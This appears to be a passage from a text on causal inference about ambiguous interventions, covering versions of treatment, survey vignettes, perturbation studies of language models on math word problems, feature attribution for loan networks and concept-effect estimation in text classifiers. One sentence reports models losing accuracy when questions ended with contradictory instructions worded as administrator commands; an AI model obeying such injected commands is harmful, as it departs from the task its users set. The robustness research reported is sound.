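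The two examples also differ in the data a researcher would see. When only the total matters, people with the same total have the same risk of heart disease whether or not they have Disease 1. In the first example, the published probabilities imply that among people with a medium total, 36% of those with Disease 1 have heart disease, compared with 77% of those without it. Disease 1 is a sign of high HDL, so it carries information that the total leaves out. This difference in risk is only a warning that the total may combine causes with different effects, since a hidden confounder could also produce it, and a researcher would be lucky to have recorded a variable like Disease 1. Spirtes and Scheines worked through examples and left open whether a general algorithm could be both correct and informative when manipulations may be ambiguous.

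### Versions of a treatment

Epidemiologists discuss the same problem as one of versions of treatment, and call a treatment that has several versions a compound treatment. VanderWeele and Hernán (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, write Y(a, k) for a patient's outcome when someone sets the treatment to a by means k. If a is surgery, k might be the surgeon. An analyst can ignore the versions if

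Y(a, k) = Y(a, k′)

for every patient and every pair of versions. This condition, treatment variation irrelevance, can hold for one outcome and fail for another, as it did for heart disease and Disease 1 in the second cholesterol example.

Even a detailed protocol can leave important differences between versions of a treatment unspecified. Hernán and Robins imagine two randomised trials of an operation, with identical populations and protocols that do not mention how to match patients with surgeons. In one trial, experienced surgeons operate on the high-risk patients and almost nobody dies. In the other, the hospital assigns surgeons without regard to risk or experience, and many high-risk patients die. Randomisation worked in both trials, but they tested different versions of the operation.

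One response is to specify the treatment more precisely. Lundberg (2019), in *Versions of Treatment*, retells an example by the epidemiologist Miguel Hernán about the London cholera epidemic of 1854, which the physician John Snow traced to water. "Does drinking water kill?" is too vague a question. A better one is whether a swig of fresh water from the Broad Street pump between 31 August and 10 September kills, compared with drinking only from other pumps. Even this question doesn't specify whether the drinker starts rehydration treatment if diarrhoea sets in. This approach requires knowing which version each person received, and dividing participants among many versions leaves few people in each. VanderWeele and Hernán add that it may not answer the question people have. For example, a patient who cannot choose her surgeon wants to know how surgery turns out on average.

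A researcher can instead estimate that average and state which versions went into it. VanderWeele and Hernán prove that, even when the versions differ, the usual estimate compares the mean outcome if everyone had the treatment, each in the version they would have received anyway, with the corresponding mean for the control. The researcher does not need to record the versions, but without randomisation she must adjust for common causes of treatment and version, such as a health plan that influences both whether a patient has surgery and who performs it.

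The average effect applies only to the mix of versions that produced it. If 70% of patients receive diet A and 30% diet B, lowering total cholesterol by 30 units changes the average risk by 0.7 × (−3) + 0.3 × 3 = −1.2 points. In a town with the opposite mix, the change is +1.2 points. VanderWeele and Hernán also note that treatment may be better than control on average even when one rarely used version of the control would be better than every version of the treatment.

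Similar results from different versions of an intervention can provide evidence about the factor itself. Yanovski and colleagues, quoted in *Causal models and causal modelling in obesity*, point out that nobody can randomly assign weight loss, only interventions that may lead to it. Exercise or a diet with more fruit might improve health even without weight loss. But if several interventions that work through different mechanisms produce similar weight loss and similar improvements in health, the weight loss is a plausible explanation. This evidence is more convincing when the interventions differ more. Five diets that all lowered LDL and left HDL unchanged would have similar effects, but we couldn't use those results to predict what diet B does.

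### How much precision is enough?

The demand for finer specification seems to have no end, because every treatment has versions, and each version has versions of its own. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives the example of starting breastfeeding, which may then continue for weeks or months, with or without other food, at the breast or from a bottle.

Hernán and his colleagues reply that versions of a treatment matter only if their outcomes differ. A study of exercise does not need to specify whether people run round the park clockwise or anticlockwise. Hernán and Robins consider absolute precision "neither necessary nor possible", but they admit that nobody can be certain of having specified enough. Experts have to agree on how much is enough from what they currently know, and they would have to reconsider if, say, leaning to the right while running turned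 out to be harmful. This is a sensible rule for when to stop specifying, but a researcher can apply it only if she already knows a good deal about the effects she is studying.

Some epidemiologists think the standard excludes too much. According to *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, it would prevent them from calling obesity or high cholesterol a cause, and would turn the study of causes into a study of interventions. Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2016), in their *Authors' Reply* to critics, ask what makes an intervention well defined. *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* defends the standard with an example of a vague claim, that obesity causes 100,000 deaths a year. The claim does not specify whether people without obesity would have less fat at the waist or at the hips, and current evidence suggests that the difference matters.

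In *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, Pearl instead holds that causal relations exist independently of interventions, which are only a convenient way to investigate them. As Lundberg explains this position, a causal question is vague only if the graph is not precise enough. For cholesterol, both views lead to much the same practical advice, which is to discover LDL and HDL and put them in the model. The views differ on whether the effect of total cholesterol was undefined before that discovery or the researchers merely had the wrong graph.

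With a neural network, a researcher can at least run 20 versions of an edit on the same input and easily check whether their effects differ. However, she can only test versions she has thought of.

### Confounding, fat hands and measurement error

Ambiguous manipulation is easy to mistake for confounding. Smoking and exercise both affect a person's weight and risk of death, so they can look like different ways of setting weight. But, as Lundberg notes, one could draw them as confounders. The two problems differ in whether the supposed cause can still vary when the other variables are fixed. Among people who smoke and exercise equally, weight still varies, so adjusting for smoking and exercise leaves something to compare. If LDL and HDL are fixed, total cholesterol cannot vary. Randomisation also distinguishes the two problems, because it removes confounding by smoking but did nothing to reconcile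 the trials of diets A and B.

A fat-handed intervention changes the target factor and also affects the outcome by another route. An edit is fat-handed if it makes an off-target change that affects the output, as the added sentence of praise did by making the film reviews longer.

Ambiguous manipulations are harder to distinguish from fat-handed interventions in an example from Hernán and Robins. Zeus gains 20 kilograms between the ages of 35 and 40, in one universe by exercising less and in another by eating more. He dies of a heart attack at 49 only in the universe where he exercised less. Hernán and Robins conclude that "weight gain of 20 kg" is too vague to have a definite effect. If the outcomes differed because the two methods put fat in different parts of his body, the manipulation was ambiguous, because his weight doesn't determine where the fat is. If he died because lack of exercise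 harmed his heart regardless of his weight, the intervention was fat-handed. Recording where the fat went would explain the different outcomes only if the manipulation was ambiguous.

Spirtes points out in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference* that whether an action counts as a manipulation of a given variable depends on which other variables the researcher includes in the model. For example, an exercise programme may manipulate only weight in a model that leaves out fitness, but it manipulates both weight and fitness in a model that includes them.

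A manipulation can be ambiguous even when there is no measurement error, meaning that every recorded value matches the true one. The two problems are hard to separate when a researcher turns a scale into two categories. VanderWeele and Hernán use data on 229 older adults who answered a questionnaire that scores loneliness from 20 to 80. Counting scores above 35 as high, they estimate that high loneliness raises a later depression score by 2.44 points on a scale from 0 to 60 (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 4.85), assuming no unmeasured confounding. If someone with a true score of 33 scored 37, a better questionnaire could correct that measurement error, but even with a perfect questionnaire, "high" would cover everything from 36 to 80. The estimate corresponds to a trial that nobody could realistically run, in which each person is given a level of loneliness drawn at random from those observed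 among similar people in the high or the low group.

### When the reader fills in the rest

An instruction to change total cholesterol leaves some details open, and the diet determines them. In a survey experiment, the respondent fills in the details that the text leaves open. Political scientists often randomly vary one fact in a vignette, a short fictional scenario that respondents read. *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) shows that changing one fact also changes what readers believe about others. A reader who learns that a country is a democracy will probably also think it more likely to be rich or a US ally. Changing the patient's gender in a medical question could similarly change what a language model infers about the patient's other characteristics.

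Two versions of a vignette are information equivalent if they lead readers to the same beliefs about everything except the target factor. In symbols, B(Z = 1) = B(Z = 0), where Z is the version and B is the reader's background beliefs. If the versions lead to different background beliefs and those beliefs affect the answer, the vignette is a fat-handed intervention on the reader's beliefs. Suppose readers assume that 60% of democracies and 10% of other countries are US allies, and that support for attacking a country is 10 points lower if it is a democracy and 20 points lower if it is an ally. Describing the country as a democracy then lowers support by 10 + (0.6 − 0.1) × 20 = 20 points, and half of that drop comes from readers' beliefs about an alliance that the vignette never mentioned.

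In July 2015, Dafoe and colleagues gave 3,080 Americans a vignette about a country that was six months away from its first nuclear bomb. At random, the country was either a democracy or not. The researchers also varied how they tried to stop readers from drawing further conclusions:

- A basic vignette gave little other information.
- A second added details about the country's military strength, trade and alliances.
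- A third told how an officer had shot the president of a fragile democracy. Either the president died and the army took over, or the president survived and so did the democracy. Where a bullet hits is largely a matter of luck, so the outcome should not reveal much else about the country. Dafoe and colleagues call this design an embedded natural experiment.

Some readers of each vignette also saw a request to treat the situation as general and not think of a specific country.

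To test for information equivalence, the researchers asked about ten background features, including the country's religion, wealth and oil reserves. Most of the questions were about features that correlate with democracy in the real world, and they referred to the country as it was ten years earlier, so that readers would not treat the answers as consequences of the present government. If the vignettes were equivalent, the answers should not have depended on whether the country was a democracy.

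With the basic vignette, beliefs about all ten features differed significantly, always in the direction that real-world correlations would suggest. The request to think in general terms had little effect. Adding details reduced the differences for alliances and trade, and for closely related matters such as joint military exercises, but left large differences for region, wealth, religion, race and oil. The assassination story worked best. It produced more similar beliefs about alliances and trade than the vignette that stated those facts outright.

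People were still less willing to attack a democracy in all three vignettes, and the estimated effect was slightly larger with the assassination story. So the extra beliefs did not account for the result here, but the researchers could not have known that from the basic vignette alone.

The more details a vignette specifies, the more likely it is to describe a country that readers find implausible. Specifying one detail can also widen the gap between what readers of different versions believe about another. For example, if the scenario takes place in the Middle East, readers can infer more about the country's religion from learning that it is a democracy, because the two are more strongly correlated there than in the world as a whole.

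The assassination story applies only to fragile democracies, and readers might sympathise with a president who survived a shooting. Dafoe and colleagues checked for this by reversing the story, making the victim a dictator whose death led to democracy. A successful assassination now had the opposite effect on support for an attack, but the estimated effect of democracy was similar. This suggests that the estimate is stable across versions, because sympathy for a survivor would have pushed it the other way in the second story.

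In another experiment, the researchers tested whether subsidised childcare makes people more willing to accept a demanding promotion. Readers may assume that a firm with such a policy is family-friendly in other ways, so one vignette described a firm that allocated its free childcare places by lottery, and varied only whether the reader had won one. Winners and losers still held different beliefs about the firm, though the difference was smaller than in the basic version, so the lottery did not produce full information equivalence. One possible reason is that the vignette did not give the odds, so winners could infer that the firm offered many places and losers that it offered few.

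## Word problems and loan tables: inputs whose parts depend on one another

Readers of the survey vignettes filled in details that the text left out. An arithmetic problem or a loan application states the related facts, and editing one changes how it fits with the rest. Changing a number in a word problem changes the correct answer and may make the arithmetic harder. A researcher who raises the income on a loan application must also decide whether to raise the savings.

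### Changing the numbers but not the answer

Suppose Mark has 12 trees and plants 13 more. In the causal graph that Stolfo, Jin and colleagues (2022) drew in *A Causal Framework to Quantify the Robustness of Mathematical Reasoning*, the operands N (12 and 13) and the operation O (addition) determine the correct result G (25). The surface wording S is everything that doesn't affect the calculation, such as whether Mark plants trees or roses. R is the model's answer.

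N → G, O → G, G → R
N → R, S → R

If the model solves the problem properly, the operands affect its answer only through the correct result. The arrows in the second line stand for shortcuts, such as favouring a number that was common in the training data.

To measure the total effect of the operands, Stolfo and colleagues replace them with random ones, whatever the new result. To measure the direct effect, they choose only operands that give the same result, which blocks the route through G. They treat the text in the same way:

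| Effect | First problem | Second problem | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operands, total | 87 candies shared among 29 friends | 35 candies shared among 5 friends | 3 and 7 |
| Operands, direct | 13 buildings with 10 classrooms each | 65 buildings with 2 classrooms each | 130 and 130 |
| Text, total | Sean has 23 whistles, 6 more than Charles | Jovana has 23 pounds of shells and adds 6 | 17 and 29 |
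| Wording, direct | 6 cases of 17 T-shirts | 6 tickets each for 17 friends | 102 and 102 |

A good model changes its answer for the pairs with different results and keeps it for the others. The operation has no row because changing it also changes the wording. We can see its influence only indirectly, from the difference between the last two rows.

The results come from older models, from 2019 to 2023, which had to give the answer as the next word, without working through the problem first. GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, two open models, changed their answers almost as often when the correct result stayed the same as when it changed. OpenAI's GPT-3 Davinci-003 did much better, changing its answer for only 17% of the pairs with the same correct result, but that figure rose to 87% on problems with three operands.

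The measure also rises when a model makes more mistakes, so the 87% may not show that the particular numbers have a strong influence. Suppose a model solves each problem with probability p, independently, and never gives the same wrong answer twice. Its answers to two problems with the same result then differ with probability 1 − p², which is 17% when p = 0.91 and 87% when p = 0.36. Under these assumptions, which are not in the paper, the whole increase could come from three-operand problems being harder.

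Changing the operands can change a problem's difficulty even when the result stays the same. Multiplying 13 by 10 only requires appending a zero, whereas multiplying 65 by 2 requires carrying a digit. The direct effect therefore includes the effect of any unintended change in difficulty, along with the shortcuts that Stolfo and colleagues wanted to detect.

### New names and larger numbers

Difficulty became the main point of contention over a better-known experiment. GSM8K is a public set of grade-school word problems, and a model may have met its questions in training. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 of them into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. The target factor was familiarity. Each version was meant to be the same problem, except that no model could have memorised it. Most of the 25 models scored lower on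 the new versions, though some of the strongest hardly changed:

| Model | Original 100 questions (% correct) | New versions (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 |

Changing the numbers in the problems had a larger effect than changing only the names, which had little. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that the models were reproducing steps from their training data rather than reasoning.

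Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, objected that the new numbers might also be harder. In the original question behind the one template that the paper printed, a child has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings, and a tube of bouncy balls brings the total to 62 toys. The template draws the total from between 100 and 500, so it cannot reproduce that question. Ivanova and colleagues measured how accurately two models added numbers of various sizes, and estimated how often each would get all three sums in this problem right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the estimate was 86.6% with numbers close to the original and 82.1% with the template's numbers, a difference of 4.5 points compared with the model's overall drop of 5.9. For Llama 3 8B, the difference was only 0.8 points. These estimates come from a single template,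 so they show that harder numbers could explain the overall drop, but not how much of it they do explain.

In a revised paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that they had to widen the ranges slightly to generate enough valid questions, but that the models can handle numbers of this size. They checked the equations in Gemma 2 9B's written solutions and found 98.9% correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. At those rates, all four calculations in a four-step problem would be correct 95.7% of the time on GSM8K and 93.4% on the new versions. Arithmetic slips would then account for about 2.3 points of this model's 7.9-point drop. The reply is convincing for Gemma 2 9B, but it may not hold for models that are worse at arithmetic.

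The second objection is that 100 questions are too few. A model that answers 88 of them correctly could have a true accuracy from about 80% to 93%, a range that includes Phi-3.5-mini's score on the new versions. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not statistically significant under these assumptions, but they reject the assumptions. They argue that someone who understands a problem should solve every version of it, so there should be hardly any random variation. That is reasonable when only the names change, but even someone who understands the problem can make a mistake when the numbers change.

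Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, tested both objections by rerunning 20 of the models, with a statistical method that allows for some questions being harder than others. Only eight models showed a significant change. The numbers in the new versions were indeed larger. At the size where the two sets differ most, the share of numbers up to that size is 12 percentage points lower in the new versions. Długosz and colleagues then adjusted for a question's total load of digits:

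γ = Σ log₁₀(n), summed over the whole numbers n in the question

For the original toy problem, γ is the logarithm of 62 × 31 × 8 × 9, or 5.1. A version with 300 toys, including 60 blocks, 50 animals and 40 rings, has a γ of 7.6. After this adjustment, the drop was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

The causes seem to differ between models. Phi-2's drop disappeared when the model wrote a short program and left the calculation to the computer, which suggests that arithmetic was the problem. Gemma 2 9B's drop did not depend on the size of the numbers, which is consistent with the check of its equations, and Długosz and colleagues attribute the drop to patterns learnt in training. The original interpretation may therefore be right for only some models. Losing significance after adjusting for γ is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the adjustment can make an estimate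 less certain without making it smaller.

### What newer models do

Długosz and colleagues tested no recent models, but *MathRobust-LV*, published in late 2025, still reported lower scores on the GSM-Symbolic questions for every model it tried. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, avoided the problem of larger numbers by keeping the numbers and answers of 100 questions fixed and changing other things, such as the phrasing, spelling or layout. Of the four models tested, which included o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the stronger ones coped well with these surface changes. All four did badly when the question rested on an impossible premise, because they calculated an answer instead of pointing out the problem. All four also lost more than a fifth of their usual accuracy when the question ended with contradictory instructions,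 some of them worded as commands from an administrator. This loss is hard to attribute to weak reasoning, because a model that obeys such a command may still have understood the arithmetic.

The most striking result in *GSM-Symbolic* has a similar weakness. Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause that looked relevant but was not meant to affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and the added clause is that five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. Several models subtracted those five from the total. Such clauses lowered GPT-4o's score from 94.9% to 63.1%, and some models' scores fell far more.

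The added clause about small kiwis can change what a reader infers about the rest of the problem, as the word "democracy" can in the survey vignettes, because the reader might assume it was mentioned for a reason. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested this idea on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original clauses were never published, so Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new ones, and GPT-5.5 judged whether each was irrelevant. Accuracy fell about as much as in the original study when all the clauses were used, but it fell by no more than two points with the 117 judged irrelevant, a drop statistically indistinguishable from zero. In one rejected clause, an item had been on sale for €12 the month before, which leaves some doubt about which price to use.

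GPT-4o was the 2024 version, so cleaner edits rather than better models explain why its drop disappeared. However, a language model that selects obviously irrelevant clauses may also remove those that language models find difficult. When Opus 4.6 was used as a second judge, it accepted about three times as many clauses, and the drops were still indistinguishable from zero. This makes the result more credible, but a better test would be to have people solve the same questions and see which clauses mislead them.

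### A false income and a real raise

In a word problem, the correct answer follows from the numbers by arithmetic. The fields of a loan application depend on one another because of how people's lives work. Suppose a form asks for years of education after school, annual income and savings, with both sums in thousands. Suppose also that in the world

income := 20 + 5 × education + U₁
savings := 0.5 × income + U₂

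where U₁ and U₂ stand for everything else that affects a person's income and savings and are zero on average. The bank's network calculates

score := 2 × education + income + 2 × savings

An applicant with two years of education, an income of 30 and savings of 15 scores 64. There are at least three ways to ask what difference an income of 40 would make:

| | Education | Income | Savings | Score |
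|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant as she is | 2 | 30 | 15 | 64 |
| She writes 40 in the income field | 2 | 40 | 15 | 74 |
| She gets a raise to 40 and has time to save | 2 | 40 | 20 | 84 |
| The average applicant who earns 40 | 3 | 40 | 20 | 86 |

If the applicant lies about her income on the form, she changes only the network's income field and gains 10 points. If she gets a raise, she changes her actual income and gains 20, because her savings grow too. The last row assumes that the average applicant has two years of education and that education accounts for half of the variation in income. Under these assumptions, people who earn 40 have, on average, one more year of education than the average applicant, which adds two points that a raise would not.

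The gap is wider for education. Changing the entry from two years to four adds 4 points. If she actually studied for two more years, her income would rise to 40 and her savings to 20, and the total gain would be 24 points.

An auditor who wants to know how the network uses the income field needs the first kind of effect, and can measure it by running the network. An applicant who wants to know whether a raise would get her the loan needs the second kind, which also depends on the equations for the world. Estimating those equations from records usually requires causal sufficiency (no unrecorded common causes) or something close to it. This assumption would fail if, for example, thrifty people both earned more and saved more, and the records didn't include thrift.

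### Which applicants to average over

Failing to separate these questions has caused a long dispute about feature attribution, which divides the credit for a network's output among its input fields. A popular method, based on Shapley values, starts from the average output over all applicants and reveals one applicant's fields one at a time. It credits each field with the resulting change in output, averaged over every possible order.

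At each step, the fields that are still hidden need some values. If T is the set of revealed fields, there are two obvious ways to average over the rest:

conditional: E[ f(x_T, X_rest) | X_T = x_T ]
interventional: E[ f(x_T, X_rest) ]

The conditional version averages only over applicants who share the revealed values, while the interventional version averages over all applicants. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced the software package SHAP in 2017 and based its theory on the conditional version. Because that version is hard to compute, they approximated it with the interventional one, and other researchers then tried to improve on the approximation. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that the interventional version is the right one and that the theory was wrong to use the conditional version.

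Their main example works as follows when applied to loans. A network outputs 1 if the income field is high and 0 otherwise, and ignores education. Half the applicants have both high income and high education, and the other half have neither. For an applicant who has both, the averages are:

| Fields revealed | Conditional | Interventional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Income | 1 | 1 |
| Education | 1 | 0.5 |
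| Both | 1 | 1 |

In the conditional version, revealing education first raises the average output by 0.5, because everyone with high education has a high income. Revealing it after income adds nothing. Education therefore gets a credit of 0.25, the same as income, although the network never uses education. The interventional version gives education no credit and income 0.5.

Janzing and colleagues justify the interventional version by separating a person's true features from the values that enter the algorithm. The two normally agree, but an intervention can change the input without changing the person. The true features may cause one another in any way, but the inputs cause only the output, so setting some inputs leaves the others unchanged. Averaging the output over everybody's values for the other inputs therefore gives exactly the effect of do(X_T = x_T), without requiring anyone to know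 how, for example, education affects income.

This argument seems right if the question is which fields the network uses. However, the interventional version runs the network on people with high education and low income, and this population has none. That is harmless if the network follows a simple rule. But a network trained on real applicants has had no examples of such people, so its output for them may be arbitrary. The attribution would still describe the network correctly, but it would depend partly on the network's behaviour on applications that no bank will receive.

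### Effects that pass through other fields

Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks*, agree that conditional averages can mislead, but argue that standard methods ignore any effect that one field has on the output through another. Their example is a network that predicts income from socioeconomic status, education and job. In their view, fairness requires that status affect the prediction only through education and job, if at all. Users cannot check this with an explanation that omits the indirect effect.

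They define the indirect effect as Pearl defines an effect along a path, such as the one from door to key to reward in the maze. For the direct effect, only the field itself changes, and the fields it affects keep their old values. For the loan applicant who studies for two more years, the direct effect is the four points from the education field. To get the indirect effect, we leave that field at two years but enter the income and savings she would have after four. The score is then 4 + 40 + 40 = 84, so the indirect effect is 20 points.

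An ordinary network has no connections between its inputs, so Reddy and colleagues add some, following a causal graph that the researcher supplies. In each round of training, the network first learns to predict from the real values. It then learns from values that the new connections derive, such as income from education, and is penalized when these differ from the real ones. The method assumes that the graph has no hidden confounders.

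The indirect effect of 20 didn't require these extra connections, however, because it came from running the bank's original formula on values from the equations for income and savings. The extra connections are one way to learn those equations, but a separate model of the world could also provide them for a network that a bank already uses. Either way, the indirect effect depends on the equations as well as the network. If a year of education raised income by 2 instead of 5, the indirect effect would fall from 20 to 8 without any change to the network.

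### Finding causes when the equations are known

Average effects do not explain why a bank turned down a particular applicant. In *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026) look for the facts about her that caused the decision, using Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of an actual cause. A set of facts is an actual cause if changing all of them would have changed the decision, possibly while holding some other facts at their actual values, and if no smaller part of the set would have been enough. Any fact that is neither changed nor held follows the equations. By this definition, the pill and the floor together caused agent C to turn left in the maze with a left-hand pill on grass, since changing either one alone makes no difference.

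In their running example, a loan applicant has high income, high expenses and negative cashflow, but no guarantor and no unsecured exposure. The network gives her a risk score of 0.66, and the bank counts scores of 0.5 or more as high risk. With low expenses she would score 0.41, so her high expenses are a cause of the high-risk decision. Removing the negative cashflow does not lower her score enough, because the equations then give her unsecured exposure. Removing it while keeping her exposure unchanged does change the decision, so negative cashflow is also a cause.

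It seems odd that better cashflow would leave her more exposed. The reason lies in the equation for exposure:

exposure := (negative cashflow AND no guarantor) XOR U₄

U₄ stands for unrecorded factors, and XOR means that the rule's result is reversed when U₄ is 1. The rule predicts that she has unsecured exposure, but she has none, so U₄ must be 1. Once her cashflow improves, the rule predicts no exposure, and U₄ reverses that too, so she would become exposed. If the unrecorded factor were collateral that protects her in any case, she would stay unexposed, and removing the negative cashflow would be enough to change the decision. Both versions have the same arrows and fit the same facts about her.

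Strobel and colleagues assume that the researcher already has a correct model of this kind, with the exact equations as well as the arrows, and that every variable has only two values. Under those assumptions, their algorithm finds every smallest cause. There can be many combinations to check, because each remaining fact can either follow its equation or stay fixed. The algorithm calculates the highest and lowest score that a group of combinations could produce, instead of trying each combination separately. It discards the group if the decision could never change, and divides it if the answer is unclear. In tests on artificial systems with up to 28 variables, it finished every search within three minutes.

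They also applied it to food assistance in the United States, where the equations are unusually easy to find because federal regulations state them. A network uses 20 yes-or-no fields to predict whether officials made an error in a household's benefits. Ten of the fields follow from the other ten. For example, "has an elderly or disabled member" is true if either of two other fields is true.

Across the 11 kinds of household that the network flagged for review, the algorithm found a median of 23 causes per household, compared with 50 when it treated the fields as independent. Of the 1,118 causes in that second analysis, 167 (14.9%) were spurious, because the change no longer reversed the decision once the dependent fields were recalculated. The equations used to recalculate those fields are also incomplete, since they leave out deductions and state waivers. The network is only slightly more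 accurate than always predicting "no error" (62.8% against 60.3%), so the causes explain why it flagged a household, not why an official might have made a mistake.

Twenty-three causes are a lot for a caseworker to consider, and no one could change some of them directly. The algorithm may identify "has an elderly or disabled member" as a cause, and test it by switching that field to "no" while the form still lists an elderly member. Switching it to "yes" in a real household would be a compound treatment, like lowering total cholesterol, because the new member could be elderly, disabled or both.

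## Restaurant reviews: estimating a concept's effect when only some concepts are recorded

The food-assistance network takes 20 fields as input, so we can list everything that could influence its output. We can't do this for a classifier that predicts the writer's star rating from the text of a restaurant review. A researcher might label what the review says about the food, service, ambiance and noise, but the classifier could also respond to the review's length, tone or vocabulary, or to a mention of prices, parking or a birthday. *CausaLM* acknowledges that it isn't clear which concepts a researcher should count as producing a text, or how many would be enough to cover it.

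A concept also doesn't correspond to particular words. If a researcher deletes a politician's name from an article, a classifier can probably still identify the politician from the remaining text. The labelled concepts are therefore only some of those present, and the assumption that every common cause has been recorded is almost certainly false for text. The practical question is how much the missing concepts distort the estimated effect.

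### The size of the error

Suppose the classifier's predicted rating depends on two concepts:

Y = aW + bU

W is 1 if the review praises the service and 0 if it doesn't. U is 1 if the review complains about prices, which the researcher has not recorded. She compares the average rating of reviews with and without praise for the service:

mean of Y when W = 1: a + b × (mean of U when W = 1)
mean of Y when W = 0: b × (mean of U when W = 0)

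Subtracting the second line from the first gives a + bδ, where δ is the difference in mean U between the two groups. The true effect is a, and the error, bδ, is the omitted-variable bias. This bias is zero if the unrecorded concept has no effect on the output (b = 0) or is equally common in both groups (δ = 0).

Suppose praise for the service adds 0.4 stars to the predicted rating and a complaint about prices subtracts 1. If 10% of the reviews that praise the service complain about prices, compared with 40% of the others, δ is −0.3 and the estimate is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 stars. But good service is often expensive, so the reviews that praise it may complain about prices more often. If 60% of them do, compared with 10% of the others, δ is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 stars, and the researcher would wrongly report that praising the service lowers the predicted rating.

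Recording one more concept can make the estimate worse. Suppose that mentioning a celebration adds 0.8 stars, and that 60% of the reviews that praise the service mention one, compared with 10% of the others. If neither price complaints nor celebrations are recorded, the estimate is 0.4 − 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.3, which is close to the true effect of 0.4 because the two errors nearly cancel. If the researcher records celebrations and adjusts for them, she removes the +0.4 error but not the −0.5 error, and the estimate is −0.1 again. This assumes that price complaints and celebrations are unrelated among reviews with the same W.

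The same formula applies to edits. If someone rewrites a review to praise the service, δ is the average change in U that the rewrite causes.

### Training a model to ignore one concept

When *CausaLM* appeared, software could not reliably rewrite a text so that only one concept changed. *CausaLM* therefore changes the text's representation, the list of numbers that a language model computes from the text and passes to a classifier. The language model is BERT, which Google released in 2018.

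In the main example, the researcher wants to know how far adjectives influence a classifier that judges the sentiment of political articles. The politician under discussion is a likely confounder, because a commentator who dislikes a politician will choose harsher adjectives and also express the dislike in other ways. So adjectives are the treated concept, which the representation should lose, and the politician is the control concept, which it should keep. The procedure has four steps:

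1. Take a copy of BERT and continue its usual training, in which it fills in hidden words and predicts whether one sentence follows another.
2. Attach a small predictor that guesses whether a hidden word is an adjective. Train the predictor to guess well, but adjust BERT in the opposite direction, so that its representation becomes less and less useful for guessing.
3. Attach a second predictor for the control concept, such as the politician's political orientation, and adjust BERT in the normal direction so that it keeps this information.
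4. Train one sentiment classifier on the original representation and another on the altered one, then compare their outputs for the same texts.

In the first three steps, training adjusts BERT to minimise

L = L(words) + L(sentences) + L(control) − λ L(treated)

where each L on the right is the error on one task, and λ determines how strongly training pushes the treated concept out. The minus sign rewards BERT for making the adjective predictor fail.

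The effect for one text is the sum of the absolute changes in the classifier's probabilities. If the probabilities change from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the effect is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.6. The average over many texts shows how much the concept affects the output, but not in which direction.

A researcher needs labels for both concepts and a causal graph showing which concepts to control for. She must also assume that the treated concept could change while all the others stayed the same. If she doesn't control for a confounder, training may remove part of it along with the adjectives. Sarcasm, for example, might help the predictor find adjectives, and she would then attribute its influence on the classifier to the adjectives. In experiments where the true effect was known, an earlier method that removed a concept without protecting any others tended to overestimate the effect.

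Even with a perfect list, the fourth step compares two separately trained classifiers. The second may make up for the missing adjectives by relying more on other words. The difference between the two then shows how well a classifier can do without adjectives, which may not match how much the first classifier relies on them.

### Reviews with one aspect rewritten

Testing such methods requires knowing the right answer, so Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) paid crowdworkers to write the missing texts for *CEBaB*. The workers started with 2,299 reviews of 1,084 restaurants from the booking site OpenTable. They rewrote each review to change what it said about the food, service, ambiance or noise, and tried to leave everything else alone. For example, they might change "rude waiter" to "friendly waiter", or remove it. The dataset contains 15,089 texts, including the originals.

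Five workers then labelled each aspect of each text as positive, negative or unknown, and five gave the text an overall rating from one to five stars. For 99% of the edits, most labellers agreed that the aspect had changed as intended. The edits also show how much each aspect matters to human raters and to a BERT classifier trained to predict the ratings:

| Aspect changed from negative to positive | Change in human rating (stars) | Change in BERT's prediction (stars) |
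|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues regard the two columns as well aligned, and the order is the same in both. But service moves the classifier's prediction nearly 50% more than it moves the human rating. One possible reason is an omitted-variable problem in the classifier itself. If good service tends to accompany other good things in the training reviews, a classifier can learn to treat it as a sign of them.

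The benchmark scores an explanation method on one pair of texts at a time. The reference effect is the classifier's output for the edited review minus its output for the original, with one number for each possible rating. The method predicts this list of changes, and the error is the distance between prediction and reference, averaged over all pairs. Abraham and colleagues use three distances, because a prediction can be wrong in direction, in size or in both. Take a simpler classifier with only two outputs, negative and positive, and an edit that changes them by −0.6 and +0.6:

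| Predicted changes | Cosine distance (direction only) | Difference in length (size only) | Euclidean distance (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 and +0.3 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| +0.6 and −0.6 | 2 | 0 | 1.70 |

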